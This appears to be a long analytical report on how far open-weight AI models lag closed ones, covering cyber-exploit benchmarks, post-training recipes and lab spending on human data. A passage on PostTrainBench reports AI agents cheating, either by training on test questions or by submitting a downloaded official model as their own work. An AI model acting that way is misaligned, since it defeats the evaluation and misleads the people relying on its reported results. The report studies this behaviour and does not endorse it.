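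The same test shows how much the estimated lag depends on the threshold. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, in April. If the threshold is finishing the range at least once, Kimi K3 was only about three months behind. But the two strongest closed models finished it in six and seven attempts out of ten, which would matter more to someone who needs a reliable system. UK AISI and CAISI did not convert their results into a lag in months. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability has a wide margin of error because it relies on ExploitBench alone.

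Developers' own figures can show no lag. Z.ai reported that its open model GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, slightly above the 83.8% of Anthropic's closed model Mythos 5. But eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives GLM-5.3 a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. Both tests are public, so contamination doesn't obviously explain why the gap between the two models is so much larger on ExploitBench.

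Targeted training might explain some of the disagreement. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Such practice can improve real skill as well as test scores, and CyberGym results alone can't show how much Z.ai improved each. This is also a rare case of a developer linking a change in cyber scores to post-training, although the scores still compare finished models.

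Outside tests suggest that much of GLM-5.3's skill at cyberattacks is real. The security firm Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), from Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, describes the model's ability to build working exploits as comparable to that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. Epoch AI's index puts GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview, so "comparable" is a looser standard than an equal score.

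### Subject and length of task

The lag would vary with the subject even if every benchmark were public. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, then the best Chinese model, against GPT-5, which was three months older. Kimi was half a point behind on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and slightly ahead on one of the maths tests. On Cybench, a set of security challenges, it scored 40.0% to GPT-5's 73.5%. These tests are all public, so comparing public with private benchmarks would not reveal this difference.

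The lag varies by task, and it isn't always longest on cyber tasks. For 2025, AISI's own tests gave a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months, while its *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data for a general lag of 4 to 8 months. But in July 2026 CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. That implies a general lag of six months, two months longer than the lag CAISI measured on cyber tasks. Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, compared with four months on its general index.

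The length of the task may matter as much as the subject. AISI's two results for GLM-5.2 both concern cyber skills, but the model was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven on a long one. Kimi K2 Thinking likewise kept up with GPT-5 at answering questions but fell behind when it had to act over many steps. An index of mostly short questions would therefore tend to show a shorter lag than one of long tasks. However, AISI has only a few ranges, and nobody has run a large study that varies task length while holding the subject fixed.

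### How hard the testers try

A model's score also depends on elicitation, the work testers do to get its best performance. The choice of prompt can change a score by more than the gap being measured. CAISI ran its maths tests with a prompt format that Z.ai recommends for GLM-5.2, and the model scored 5 to 10% lower without it. No closed model beat GLM-5.2 by more than 2.2 points on any of those tests.

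Small differences in set-up can matter too. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint test published later that month. That 2.6-point difference is about a third of Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2.

A model's token budget has a large effect on its absolute score. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of a study by other researchers, GPT-5.3 Codex could complete about half of the cyber tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. When the researchers reran its failures with a budget of 10 million tokens, that task length rose to 10.5 hours. Rerunning only the closed model's failures with a larger budget would greatly exaggerate its lead.

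Raising the token limit for all models seems to change the lag much less. When AISI raised the limit on its short tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, the open models still matched the same closed ones. AISI did not tune its set-up for open models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly as a result.

Evaluators normally give each model the same number of tokens, not the same amount of money. At advertised prices, a full run on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the same dollar budget, V4-Pro could use about 70 times as many tokens as Opus. That might shorten its lag, unless it gets stuck for reasons that more attempts wouldn't fix.

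Both governments' evaluators also switched off the filters and other safeguards around the closed models when they measured capability. Their results are better evidence about models than about products, because ordinary customers of Anthropic or OpenAI can't use the versions the evaluators tested.

### Closed models that few people can use

Closed labs sometimes finish a model well before they release it, or release it only to a few customers. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave only selected cyber defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview. Leaving out such models makes the score gap look much smaller. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 was 19.3 points behind GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, but 35.8 behind Mythos Preview.

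Counting models that aren't publicly available hardly changes the backward-looking lag. GLM-5.2's cyber lag is about four months because Opus 4.6 reached a similar level in February, and a stronger model that arrived in April doesn't change that date. GLM-5.3 scored high enough on Epoch AI's cyber index for the April models to matter, but GPT-5.5 was publicly available in the same month as Mythos Preview, so counting Mythos Preview makes little difference. A secret model would lengthen the lag only if it had reached the open model's score before any known closed model did, which outsiders can't check.

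Restricted models matter much more for predicting when open models will reach today's frontier. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capability. AISI estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months from matches with closed models released up to February, but warned that this doesn't predict how soon open models will repeat the April jump.

The best closed models have since improved again. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy, a range with stronger security than The Last Ones, in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed every time. AISI has not yet tested other developers' models on Zero Energy, so the lag for open models on that range is unknown.

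## How much of the gap comes from post-training?

Nobody outside the closed labs can measure how much of their lead comes from post-training, because the experiment requires their private recipes or their base models. The nearest substitutes suggest that post-training could explain much of the gap in coding, maths and instruction following, but less of the gap in factual knowledge. One company trained an open-weight model privately and narrowed its gap with the best closed models by 15% to 91%, depending on the test and the source of the scores.

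### Splitting a gap in two

Write a finished model's score as S(B, P), where B is the base model and P is the post-training recipe. With an open and a closed version of each, there are four possible models. The scores in this table are invented:

| | Open recipe | Closed recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Open base | 60 | 72 |
| Closed base | 70 | 80 |

The gap between the all-open and all-closed models is 20 points. To split it, we can start from the all-open model and replace one part at a time with its closed counterpart. Replacing the recipe first raises the score from 60 to 72, and replacing the base then adds 8. But if we replace the base first, the score rises from 60 to 70, and the closed recipe adds only 10. Post-training therefore accounts for 12 or 10 points depending on the order, and neither order is more correct.

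The answers differ because the base and the recipe interact. With the base written first in each pair, the interaction is

S(closed, closed) − S(open, closed) − S(closed, open) + S(open, open) = 80 − 72 − 70 + 60 = −2

The minus sign means that the two improvements overlap, so each adds two points less when the other is already present. One possible reason is that the closed base has already learned some of what the closed recipe teaches. Another is that points are harder to gain near the top of a percentage scale, which accounts for the whole interaction in this example. The closed recipe multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.71 on either base, so the interaction is zero in log-odds, and post-training accounts for 55% of the gap whichever improvement is counted first.

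The interaction could also be positive. A model learns nothing from reinforcement learning on problems it never solves, so an expensive training run might improve a strong base a lot and a weak one only a little. Anyone who tried the closed recipe on a weak open base would then see a small gain and might wrongly conclude that post-training hardly matters.

With real models, outsiders see only the 60 and the 80. They would need a closed lab's recipe to get the 72 and its base model to get the 70. Either number would give one of the two answers, but calculating the interaction requires both.

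The gap between two recipes is also distinct from the value of post-training itself, though the two are easy to confuse. If post-training added 50 points to both an open base model and a closed one, it would account for most of each score but none of the difference between them.

### Tülu 3 and Meta's private recipe

An early comparison, from November 2024, used the same base models for both pipelines. Meta had released Llama 3.1 both as a base model and as an "instruct" version post-trained on private data. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, post-trained the same base models with its own recipe, Tülu 3, and published the data, code and settings. In Ai2's tests, its version averaged between two and three points higher than Meta's at both 8 and 70 billion parameters (model weights). Meta's version scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

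By late 2024, a published recipe, Ai2's Tülu 3, could match Meta's private one on the same base model. But Ai2 chose the tests and used some of them to guide its work, which gave Tülu 3 an advantage. The comparison was also with Meta's recipe, not OpenAI's or Anthropic's, and came only two months after OpenAI released o1-preview, so it provides little evidence about the long reinforcement learning runs that followed.

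Amazon's more recent Rufus-Air comparison has the same design and a similar limitation, since all three of its recipes were for downloadable models.

### AI agents as post-trainers

Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, also hold the base fixed, but they ask AI agents to do the post-training. In each run, an agent gets a small base model, one benchmark to improve and ten hours on a single H100 GPU. It has internet access but no starter code or training data. The four base models, which have between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, are two Qwen3 models from Alibaba, Google's Gemma 3 and Hugging Face's SmolLM3. Each agent trains a separate model for every combination of base model and benchmark, which makes 28 models across the seven benchmarks. The researchers compare these with the developers' own post-trained versions.

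In March 2026, the official versions averaged 51.1, the base models 7.5 and the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, 23.2. Agents have since improved a great deal. *TrainExplorer* (2026), published in November, reports scores of 36.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0 for its own system, which runs several copies of the open-weight GLM-5.2 as a team. The copies choose methods from a library of over 300 papers and change one part of the training at a time to isolate the cause of each improvement. GLM-5.2 scored only 31.7 when run through Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding tool.

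The weighting of the average makes these scores easier to interpret. Rank and colleagues weight each benchmark by

1 / (official score − base score)

so an agent's position between the base average and the official average equals the mean share of the official gain that it recovers on the seven benchmarks. For TrainExplorer this is

(39.02 − 7.53) / (51.14 − 7.53) = 72%

The best agent in March recovered 36%. TrainExplorer's share varies widely by skill:

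| Benchmark | Base models | Official versions | TrainExplorer | Share of official gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 29.2 | 11.4 | 35% |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 1.3 | 70.2 | 34.7 | 49% |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 43.3 | 30.9 | 63% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 71.5 | 59.0 | 79% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 36.2 | 31.8 | 84% |
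| School maths (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 87.0 | 78.5 | 87% |
| Calling software tools (BFCL) | 1.5 | 85.0 | 92.0 | 108% |

These shares overstate the agents' progress. Base models often fail because they don't answer in the required format, which is why they score 8.5% on GPQA when random guessing would give 25%. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, the base models' average rose to 18.1 without any training. With 18.1 as the starting point, TrainExplorer closes 63% of the gap to the official versions, and March's best agent closes only 15%.

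The agents also have an easier job than the developers did. An agent can sacrifice everything else to improve on one benchmark, while an official version has to chat, reason, write code and handle several languages with a single set of weights. One agent raised Gemma 3 to 89% on tool calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version, but the resulting model would make a poor general assistant. Some agents also cheated, by training on the test questions or by downloading the official version and submitting it as their own. An AI judge looks for cheating and assigns the base model's score to any run it catches, but cheating that it misses would inflate the results.

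PostTrainBench measures how close automated post-training has come to the developers' recipes for small downloadable models, but not how much better Anthropic's or OpenAI's recipe for a flagship model is. The agents' rapid improvement makes a shortage of engineering skill a less convincing explanation for the gap, since anyone can now use an agent to do some of the work. The official recipes still use far more compute, with thousands of GPU hours compared with ten for the agents.

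### Private training on an open model

The closest real substitute for the missing 72 is an open-weight model that a company has trained further in private. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, did this with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company first continued pretraining on a large dataset, mostly code, and finished that phase with a short round of SFT. It then ran reinforcement learning on coding tasks in simulated sessions of its own editor.

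The table compares the resulting model, Composer 2, with Kimi K2.5 and the best closed model in Cursor's results. SWE-bench Multilingual tests bug fixing in several programming languages, and Terminal-Bench tests completing tasks on the command line. The rows marked "reported" use published scores for Kimi and the closed models instead of Cursor's own measurements.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Best closed model | Share of gap closed |
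|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 63.9 (GPT-5.4) | 91% |
| Terminal-Bench, Cursor's set-up | 47.3 | 61.7 | 66.5 (GPT-5.4) | 75% |
| Terminal-Bench, reported | 50.8 | 61.7 | 77.3 (GPT-5.3 Codex) | 41% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor's set-up | 65.1 | 73.7 | 76.8 (GPT-5.4) | 74% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, reported | 73.0 | 73.7 | 77.8 (Opus 4.6) | 15% |

Much of the spread comes from elicitation. Kimi scored 65.1 on SWE-bench Multilingual when Cursor ran it, but Moonshot reports 73.0. With Moonshot's figure, the improvement almost disappears, and Cursor describes the two models' performance on this test as similar. The 75% for Terminal-Bench is also slightly too high, because OpenAI's safety filters blocked five of the tasks and Cursor counted each one as a failure for GPT-5.4.

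Composer gets its best result on CursorBench, which is Cursor's own benchmark. The tasks come from the private work of Cursor's engineers, so they are unlikely to have leaked into anyone's training data. They are also larger than those in the two SWE-bench tests, with a median of 181 changed lines of code compared with 7 to 10. But Composer was trained in the same editor, on tasks Cursor chose to resemble its customers' requests, so the 91% partly measures how well Composer fits Cursor's product.

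These figures don't isolate post-training either, because continued pretraining changed the base model before reinforcement learning began. In an experiment, Cursor gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of continued pretraining, then put all three versions through the same SFT and reinforcement learning. The versions that were better at predicting code before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after it, so the extra pretraining probably accounts for some of Composer's improvement.

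It is also unclear which Kimi K2.5 weights Composer started from. Cursor calls Kimi K2.5 its base model, but the Kimi scores in the table are for the post-trained model. If Composer started from those weights, its scores reflect Moonshot's post-training as well as Cursor's.

The next version, Composer 2.5, allows a cleaner comparison because Cursor built it from the same Kimi checkpoint as Composer 2. Cursor attributes 85% of the model's total compute to its own additional training and reinforcement learning. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the company followed its Composer 2 recipe again and did not disclose the data. Cursor lists several changes, including a form of reinforcement learning that uses written feedback. Handy AI's *Model Drop* gives Composer 2.5 a score of 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, six points more than Composer 2 had scored two months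 earlier. Since the starting weights were the same, the gain came from Cursor's training.

That score put Composer 2.5 between two closed models, Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.5% and GPT-5.5 at 77.8%, so a company without a frontier base model could match frontier models on at least one coding test. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2.5 was level with Opus 4.7 but more than 13 points behind GPT-5.5. A better post-training recipe might have closed that gap too, or Kimi K2.5 may have reached its limit.

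Cursor seems to want a better base, since it is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports that the model is about the size of the Opus and GPT models and that Cursor also intends it for work other than coding. That broader aim may be reason enough to replace Kimi, so the decision is only weak evidence that post-training had stopped producing gains.

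### How far can post-training take a given base?

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores on six benchmarks for about 7,000 models, along with the compute used to pretrain each model's base. Many of the models are different people's attempts to post-train the same base. For each level of pretraining compute, the researchers estimated the score that only 2% of post-trained models exceed, which is roughly the best result that existing recipes can get from that much pretraining.

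The best score rises with compute along an S-shaped curve:

q(C) = y₀ + L × σ(a + β log₁₀ C)

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations used in pretraining, and σ is the same function as in item response theory. The curve starts at y₀ and levels off at y₀ + L, while *a* and β set where it rises and how steeply. At 10²⁴ operations, the best attainable score is about 83% on IFEval, a test of instruction following. It is 54% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark and 56% on MMLU-Pro.

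Base models already score close to these curves on MMLU-Pro, but far below them on MATH and IFEval. Post-training therefore seems to add little knowledge but a lot of skill at maths and following instructions. If a closed model is well ahead on a knowledge test, the reason is probably better pretraining, whereas a lead in maths could come from either pretraining or the post-training recipe.

The curves also changed faster on some benchmarks than on others. The researchers fitted them to one period's models and checked them against the next period's. On four of the six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, the old curve still fitted the new models well. In maths, new models kept scoring above it, which suggests that developers were still finding ways to get more out of the same amount of pretraining.

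Some of the improvement in maths scores probably comes from longer pretraining rather than post-training. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated best score on the hard maths problems rose from 3% in the earliest data to 94% in the latest. But models of the same size can use different amounts of compute, because compute also depends on the amount of training text. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens uses 15 times as much compute as one trained on a trillion. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the scores of newly released models against compute, maths scores had risen mainly for models whose bases had used the most compute, and had improved little for the rest.

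The study has other limits as a measure of recipes. Nobody assigned recipes to bases at random, so the most skilled teams may have chosen the best bases. Bases with equal compute can also differ greatly in data quality. Most of the models are open-weight, but the researchers also fit a curve to the GPQA Diamond scores of closed models with known compute, and the S-shape again worked about as well as a more flexible curve. That supports the shape of the curve, but it doesn't show whether closed labs get higher scores than open developers from the same amount of pretraining.

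### Did OpenAI reuse one base model?

If a closed lab kept the same base model for several generations, its releases would show what its post-training can do. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) say that OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 series all use the same base model as GPT-4o, and that post-training alone drove the company's progress for 18 months.

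If they are right, the effect was very large. Epoch AI's capabilities index puts GPT-5 at 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model in the summer of 2024, at 130. GPT-4o came out that spring, so OpenAI would have gained about 20 points or more without a new base. The average gap between open and closed models in early 2026 was 8 points. Differences in post-training would then be more than large enough to explain the whole gap, though that wouldn't prove that they do.

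But Kourabi and Patel present the claim as fact without citing a document or named source. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) supports a weaker version. It argues that OpenAI made GPT-5 by scaling up post-training on a smaller model than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that the methods behind reasoning models can match a given level of performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training.

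Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate and notes that it depends on the benchmark. It also doesn't identify the smaller model as GPT-4o, and its argument works just as well if OpenAI pretrained a new model of modest size for GPT-5.

Even if GPT-5 was built on GPT-4o's base, it could have started post-training with very different weights. Kourabi and Patel also report that OpenAI uses data from across its training programmes in mid-training, a stage between the main pretraining run and post-training. OpenAI's experience might not apply to its rivals either, since Kourabi and Patel credit larger pretraining runs with significant gains at Anthropic, xAI and especially Google.

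### Post-training data inside pretraining

Mid-training complicates every comparison that treats the base model as fixed, because developers can add worked solutions, sample conversations and agent transcripts to the later stages of pretraining. The model learns from this material before post-training officially begins.

Suppose a developer has a large set of worked maths solutions. If it uses them for SFT, its base model might score 20 and its finished model 60, so post-training seems to add 40 points. If it uses the same solutions in the last weeks of pretraining, the base model might score 45 and the finished model still 60. Post-training now seems to add only 15 points, although the data and the final result are the same.

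Companies also differ on where post-training begins. Cursor counts its short round of SFT as part of continued pretraining, while most developers would call it post-training. Kourabi and Patel say that labs save the records of agents' attempts in RL environments and reuse them in mid-training. A model trained on those records would have a stronger "base" because of work originally done for post-training.

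This could bias the comparisons. Tülu 3 or a PostTrainBench agent may look more effective on a base model whose developer has already taught it to answer questions, because the model needs less further training. On MMLU-Pro, base models may score close to the best post-trained models partly because their developers included exam-style questions in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. They cite Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who found that newer base models can have inflated benchmark scores because developers increasingly train on material resembling the tests.

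With a fully open model, researchers could measure the effect directly by removing the instruction-like data from pretraining, retraining the base and applying the same recipe to both versions. They can't do this with an open-weight base such as Kimi K2.5 because they don't have its pretraining data.

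## How much human data do closed labs use?

Closed labs don't publish how much human data they use. Data vendors' revenues suggest that AI developers together spend several billion dollars a year on it, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the main buyers. Open projects can also get many human judgements, but most are years old, and few come from specialists or concern current models' responses.

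### Five kinds of human data

The term covers several products, which cost very different amounts:

- A demonstration is an example response that a person writes for SFT.
- A comparison, used in RLHF, records which of two responses a person prefers.
- An expert solution is a specialist's worked answer to a hard problem, such as a complicated tax return. The model can imitate it, or a program can use the final result as an answer key for RLVR.
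- A rubric lists the points a good answer should cover and what each is worth. A doctor might spend an hour writing one, but it can then score any number of attempts at the same question.
- User feedback is whatever people reveal about a response while using a product, from a thumbs-down to an irritated follow-up question.

A lab could collect fewer labels than before and still spend far more on people, because an expert may take days to write a solution, while comparing responses may take minutes.

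### The last published counts

OpenAI hired 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, to label data for InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and rankings of responses for 33,000. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, so 33,000 prompts could yield the roughly 100,000 comparisons in Lambert's count.

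Meta used many more comparisons the following year. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 27,540 demonstrations and 1,418,091 comparisons. Meta stopped commissioning demonstrations and put the effort into comparisons because the model's own answers were often as good as the ones people wrote. Llama 2 was an open-weight model, but Meta kept these comparisons private, so its pipeline resembled a closed lab's in this respect.

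OpenAI had stopped publishing such details by March 2023, when its GPT-4 technical report left out how the company built its dataset and trained the model. The closed labs don't publish how many demonstrations or comparisons they used for their current flagship models, who the annotators were, or how often they collected new labels.

### What vendors' revenues show

Labs buy much of their human data from vendors such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Handshake, which recruit lawyers, doctors, programmers and other specialists. In this table, a figure is "disclosed" if the company published it, "reported" if it comes from press accounts, and "inferred" if it was calculated from other figures.

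| Figure | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor's revenue, first half of 2026 | $614 million | Reported |
| Part of that from makers of AI models | About $559 million | Inferred |
| Mercor's annualised revenue, June 2026 | $2 billion | Reported |
| Handshake's annualised revenue from AI training, 2026 | Nearly $1 billion | Reported |
| Surge AI's revenue, 2024 | Over $1 billion | Reported |
| Scale AI's revenue, 2024 | $870 million | Reported |
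| Mercor, Handshake and Surge combined, per year | About $4 billion | Inferred |
| Anthropic's compute bill, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | Disclosed |

Mercor's half-year revenue figure comes from financial documents seen by journalists at The Information (*Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*). About 91% of that revenue came from makers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. The June figure is from 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026), a Chinese account of the same reporting. Two people familiar with Handshake's finances gave the company's figure to The Information. The revenue figures for Surge and Scale are from TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI with $1B+ revenue* (2025).

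An annualised figure is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so an unusually good month would inflate it. Mercor also counts everything its customers pay as revenue (SiliconANGLE, 2025), and about two-thirds of that goes to the contractors.

The $4 billion total is very rough. It adds Surge's revenue for 2024 to figures from 2026, and some of the money may have paid for evaluations and RL environments, or come from companies that release open models. It also leaves out Scale, smaller vendors and anyone the labs employ directly. Ali Ansari, who runs the smaller vendor Micro1, estimated the whole market at $10 billion to $15 billion in TechCrunch's *Micro1, a Scale AI competitor, touts crossing $100M ARR*, but a vendor has an interest in a high estimate.

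Human data still seems to cost much less than compute. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports the compute bill that Anthropic disclosed in the filing. Even if Anthropic had been the only model maker buying from Mercor, the $559 million would have been about 6% of that bill.

### What open projects can use

| Dataset | Released | Comparisons | Who judged |
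|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | April 2022 | 166,353 | Crowdworkers |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 2022 | 385,000 | Reddit users, through votes |
| StackExchange | 2023 | 1,038,480 | Users of question-and-answer sites, through votes |
| HelpSteer2-Preference (NVIDIA) | October 2024 | 9,125 | Trained annotators |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (NVIDIA) | March 2025 | 40,476 | Trained annotators, including specialists |

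Open projects have plenty of comparisons. The public sets that Meta listed in 2023 contained 1.5 million, slightly more than Meta's own collection. But about 70% of the public comparisons came from StackExchange, where users vote on answers written by people, not by language models. Stanford Human Preferences, which uses Reddit comments, has the same limitation. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes how the dataset's creators inferred a preference whenever a comment got a higher score than an earlier one, even though the earlier comment had had more time to collect votes.

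HelpSteer3-Preference comes closest to what closed labs buy. NVIDIA's vendors recruited more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions, software engineering experience to judge code, and fluency to judge responses in languages other than English. Scale AI, which also worked for OpenAI until 2025, supplied the annotators for everything except the non-English responses. An open project with enough money can therefore hire from the same industry as a closed lab. But nearly half of the comparisons cover general requests, where annotators faced lower entry requirements, and none of the specialist groups covers law or medicine. The responses also come from 17 models that were popular in August 2024.

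Researchers still depend heavily on public preference datasets. *RightDiff* (2026), published in November, uses an AI model to re-annotate pairs from four of them, then trains a reward model on those pairs. A widely used mixture described in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) has about 796,000 comparisons, but only about a third reflect human judgements.

None of the vendors publishes a price per label, so any comparison of costs has to start from an hourly wage. *Surge Ai*, a page that summarises news about the industry, gives pay of $16 to $45 an hour, from a March 2026 investigation of Mercor. A typical HelpSteer3 comparison involves reading about 1,000 words, checking facts and writing a short justification, and three to five people judge each one. Suppose that four people spend 15 minutes each, or one hour in total, at $45 an hour. If the vendor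 passes on two-thirds of what it charges, as Mercor does, the price is

$45 ÷ (2/3) = $67.50 per comparison

At that price, the dataset would cost about $2.7 million, and the $559 million that Mercor earned from model makers in six months would buy about 200 such datasets. For experts who earn $200 an hour, the price rises to $300 per comparison, and the same money would buy 46 datasets. These figures are inferred, and the 15 minutes is a guess.

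Until recently, the leading open-weight developers mostly didn't buy such data. Lambert, who works on post-training at Ai2, visited several Chinese labs in 2026 and told Shao, in *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, that researchers there complained of poor quality and limited access, and did some annotation in-house. He didn't expect them to pay for experts who charge hundreds of dollars an hour. Shao had heard from a researcher in Beijing that American labs pay tens of millions of dollars for exclusive rights to some specialised datasets, and that Chinese labs wait two or three months for the exclusivity to end, then buy the same data for a tenth or a twentieth of the price. This is one person's account, reported second-hand, but if accurate, part of the lag comes from contract terms.

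Mercor has since started selling to developers of open models, according to *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* by its chief executive, Foody (2026). The company plans to open an Asian office in 2027, partly to win business from Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. The founders of Micro1 and Scale AI have criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Foody denies helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

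### Feedback from people who use the product

A company that runs its own assistant can record every prompt and response, along with ratings, requests for a second attempt and complaints in the next message. It can also show users two responses and ask which is better, which produces ready-made comparisons for the model currently in use. *Users as Annotators* (2025) studies this kind of data. Even unrated prompts are useful because they show what people want and where the model fails, and the company can send the failures to paid experts.

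OpenAI was training on customers' prompts in 2022. Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from an OpenAI web page for trying out its models, where the company repeatedly notified customers that it could train on their data. OpenAI excluded prompts from customers who had built the model into their own products. Ouyang and colleagues also trained versions of GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, and labellers judged all the models on customers' prompts. InstructGPT beat a shared baseline 73% of the time, while the versions trained on public data beat it less than 30% of the time. InstructGPT was also trained with reinforcement learning, so the customer prompts explain only part of the difference.

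Closed labs do not disclose how much user feedback they train on today, but the amount could be large. If an assistant had 100 million conversations a day and got one comparison from every thousand, it would match Meta's 1.4 million comparisons in about two weeks.

The maker of a downloadable model gets almost none of this. The conversations take place on the user's computer or a hosting company's servers, and the weights don't send them back. Lambert writes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) that there is largely no visibility into how people use open-weight models. When Cursor built Composer on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for example, Cursor, not Moonshot, could see which suggestions programmers accepted.

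Open-weight developers can also run their own services. On a visit to Z.ai, Lambert saw a display listing its service's traffic as 5.5 trillion tokens a day. Developers like Z.ai can learn from their own customers, so the lack of user feedback is a bigger problem for research groups that only publish weights.

Several projects have tried to collect feedback in the open. The best known is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people in the site's first nine months or so. That came to only about 8,000 votes per model, and visitors who came to compare chatbots may have judged answers differently than they would judge one they needed for work. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) presents a browser plugin that lets people donate their chats with any model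 and rate individual responses. WildChat, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations, supplied some of the prompts for HelpSteer3, but its conversations end in April 2024.

### Quantity, expertise or fresh labels?

More labels help only if they are the right kind. Meta got better results from its 27,540 demonstrations than from millions of examples written elsewhere. Its reward models were still improving after it had collected over a million comparisons from its own annotators, who followed its guidelines.

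Results on public data are less encouraging about the value of quantity. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares reward models trained on different public datasets. A model trained on 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes averaged 62.5 across seven tests, and one trained on 100,000 averaged 61.7. A model trained on a mixture that Ai2 assembled for one of its OLMo 2 models averaged a much higher 69.4. The ranking depends on the test, though, and on one of the seven the larger Arena set beat Ai2's mixture, 69.4 to 63.1.

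Some evidence suggests that specialist annotators produce better data. Reward models trained on HelpSteer3 scored about ten percentage points higher than the previous best on two benchmarks. But the dataset was over four times the size of its predecessor and had harder prompts, so the specialists may not account for the whole gain. The annotators' high agreement is weak evidence of their skill, because Wang and colleagues kept only the three closest judgements on each pair and dropped pairs where even those three differed widely.

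Buyers seem to value quality. Surge charged two to five times as much as Scale but overtook it in revenue, and Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025 despite having the strongest models. Expertise should matter most in fields such as law and medicine, where a layperson often can't tell which of two answers is right. Lambert expects closed labs to pull ahead in these fields, but he thinks their extra data, users and computing power have so far given them only a small lead in general capability.

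Fresh labels matter because a reward model learns to judge the kinds of responses it has seen, and its scores become less reliable as the assistant improves and its responses change. Meta therefore collected new comparisons on the latest version of Llama 2 before each round of training. It also tested two public reward models on its own helpfulness data. They agreed with Meta's annotators 53% and 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, while Meta's own reward model scored 63%. On Anthropic's older data, the better public model scored 68%, only four points behind Meta's. Meta's guidelines may explain some of the larger gap on its own data, since the public models had never learned them.

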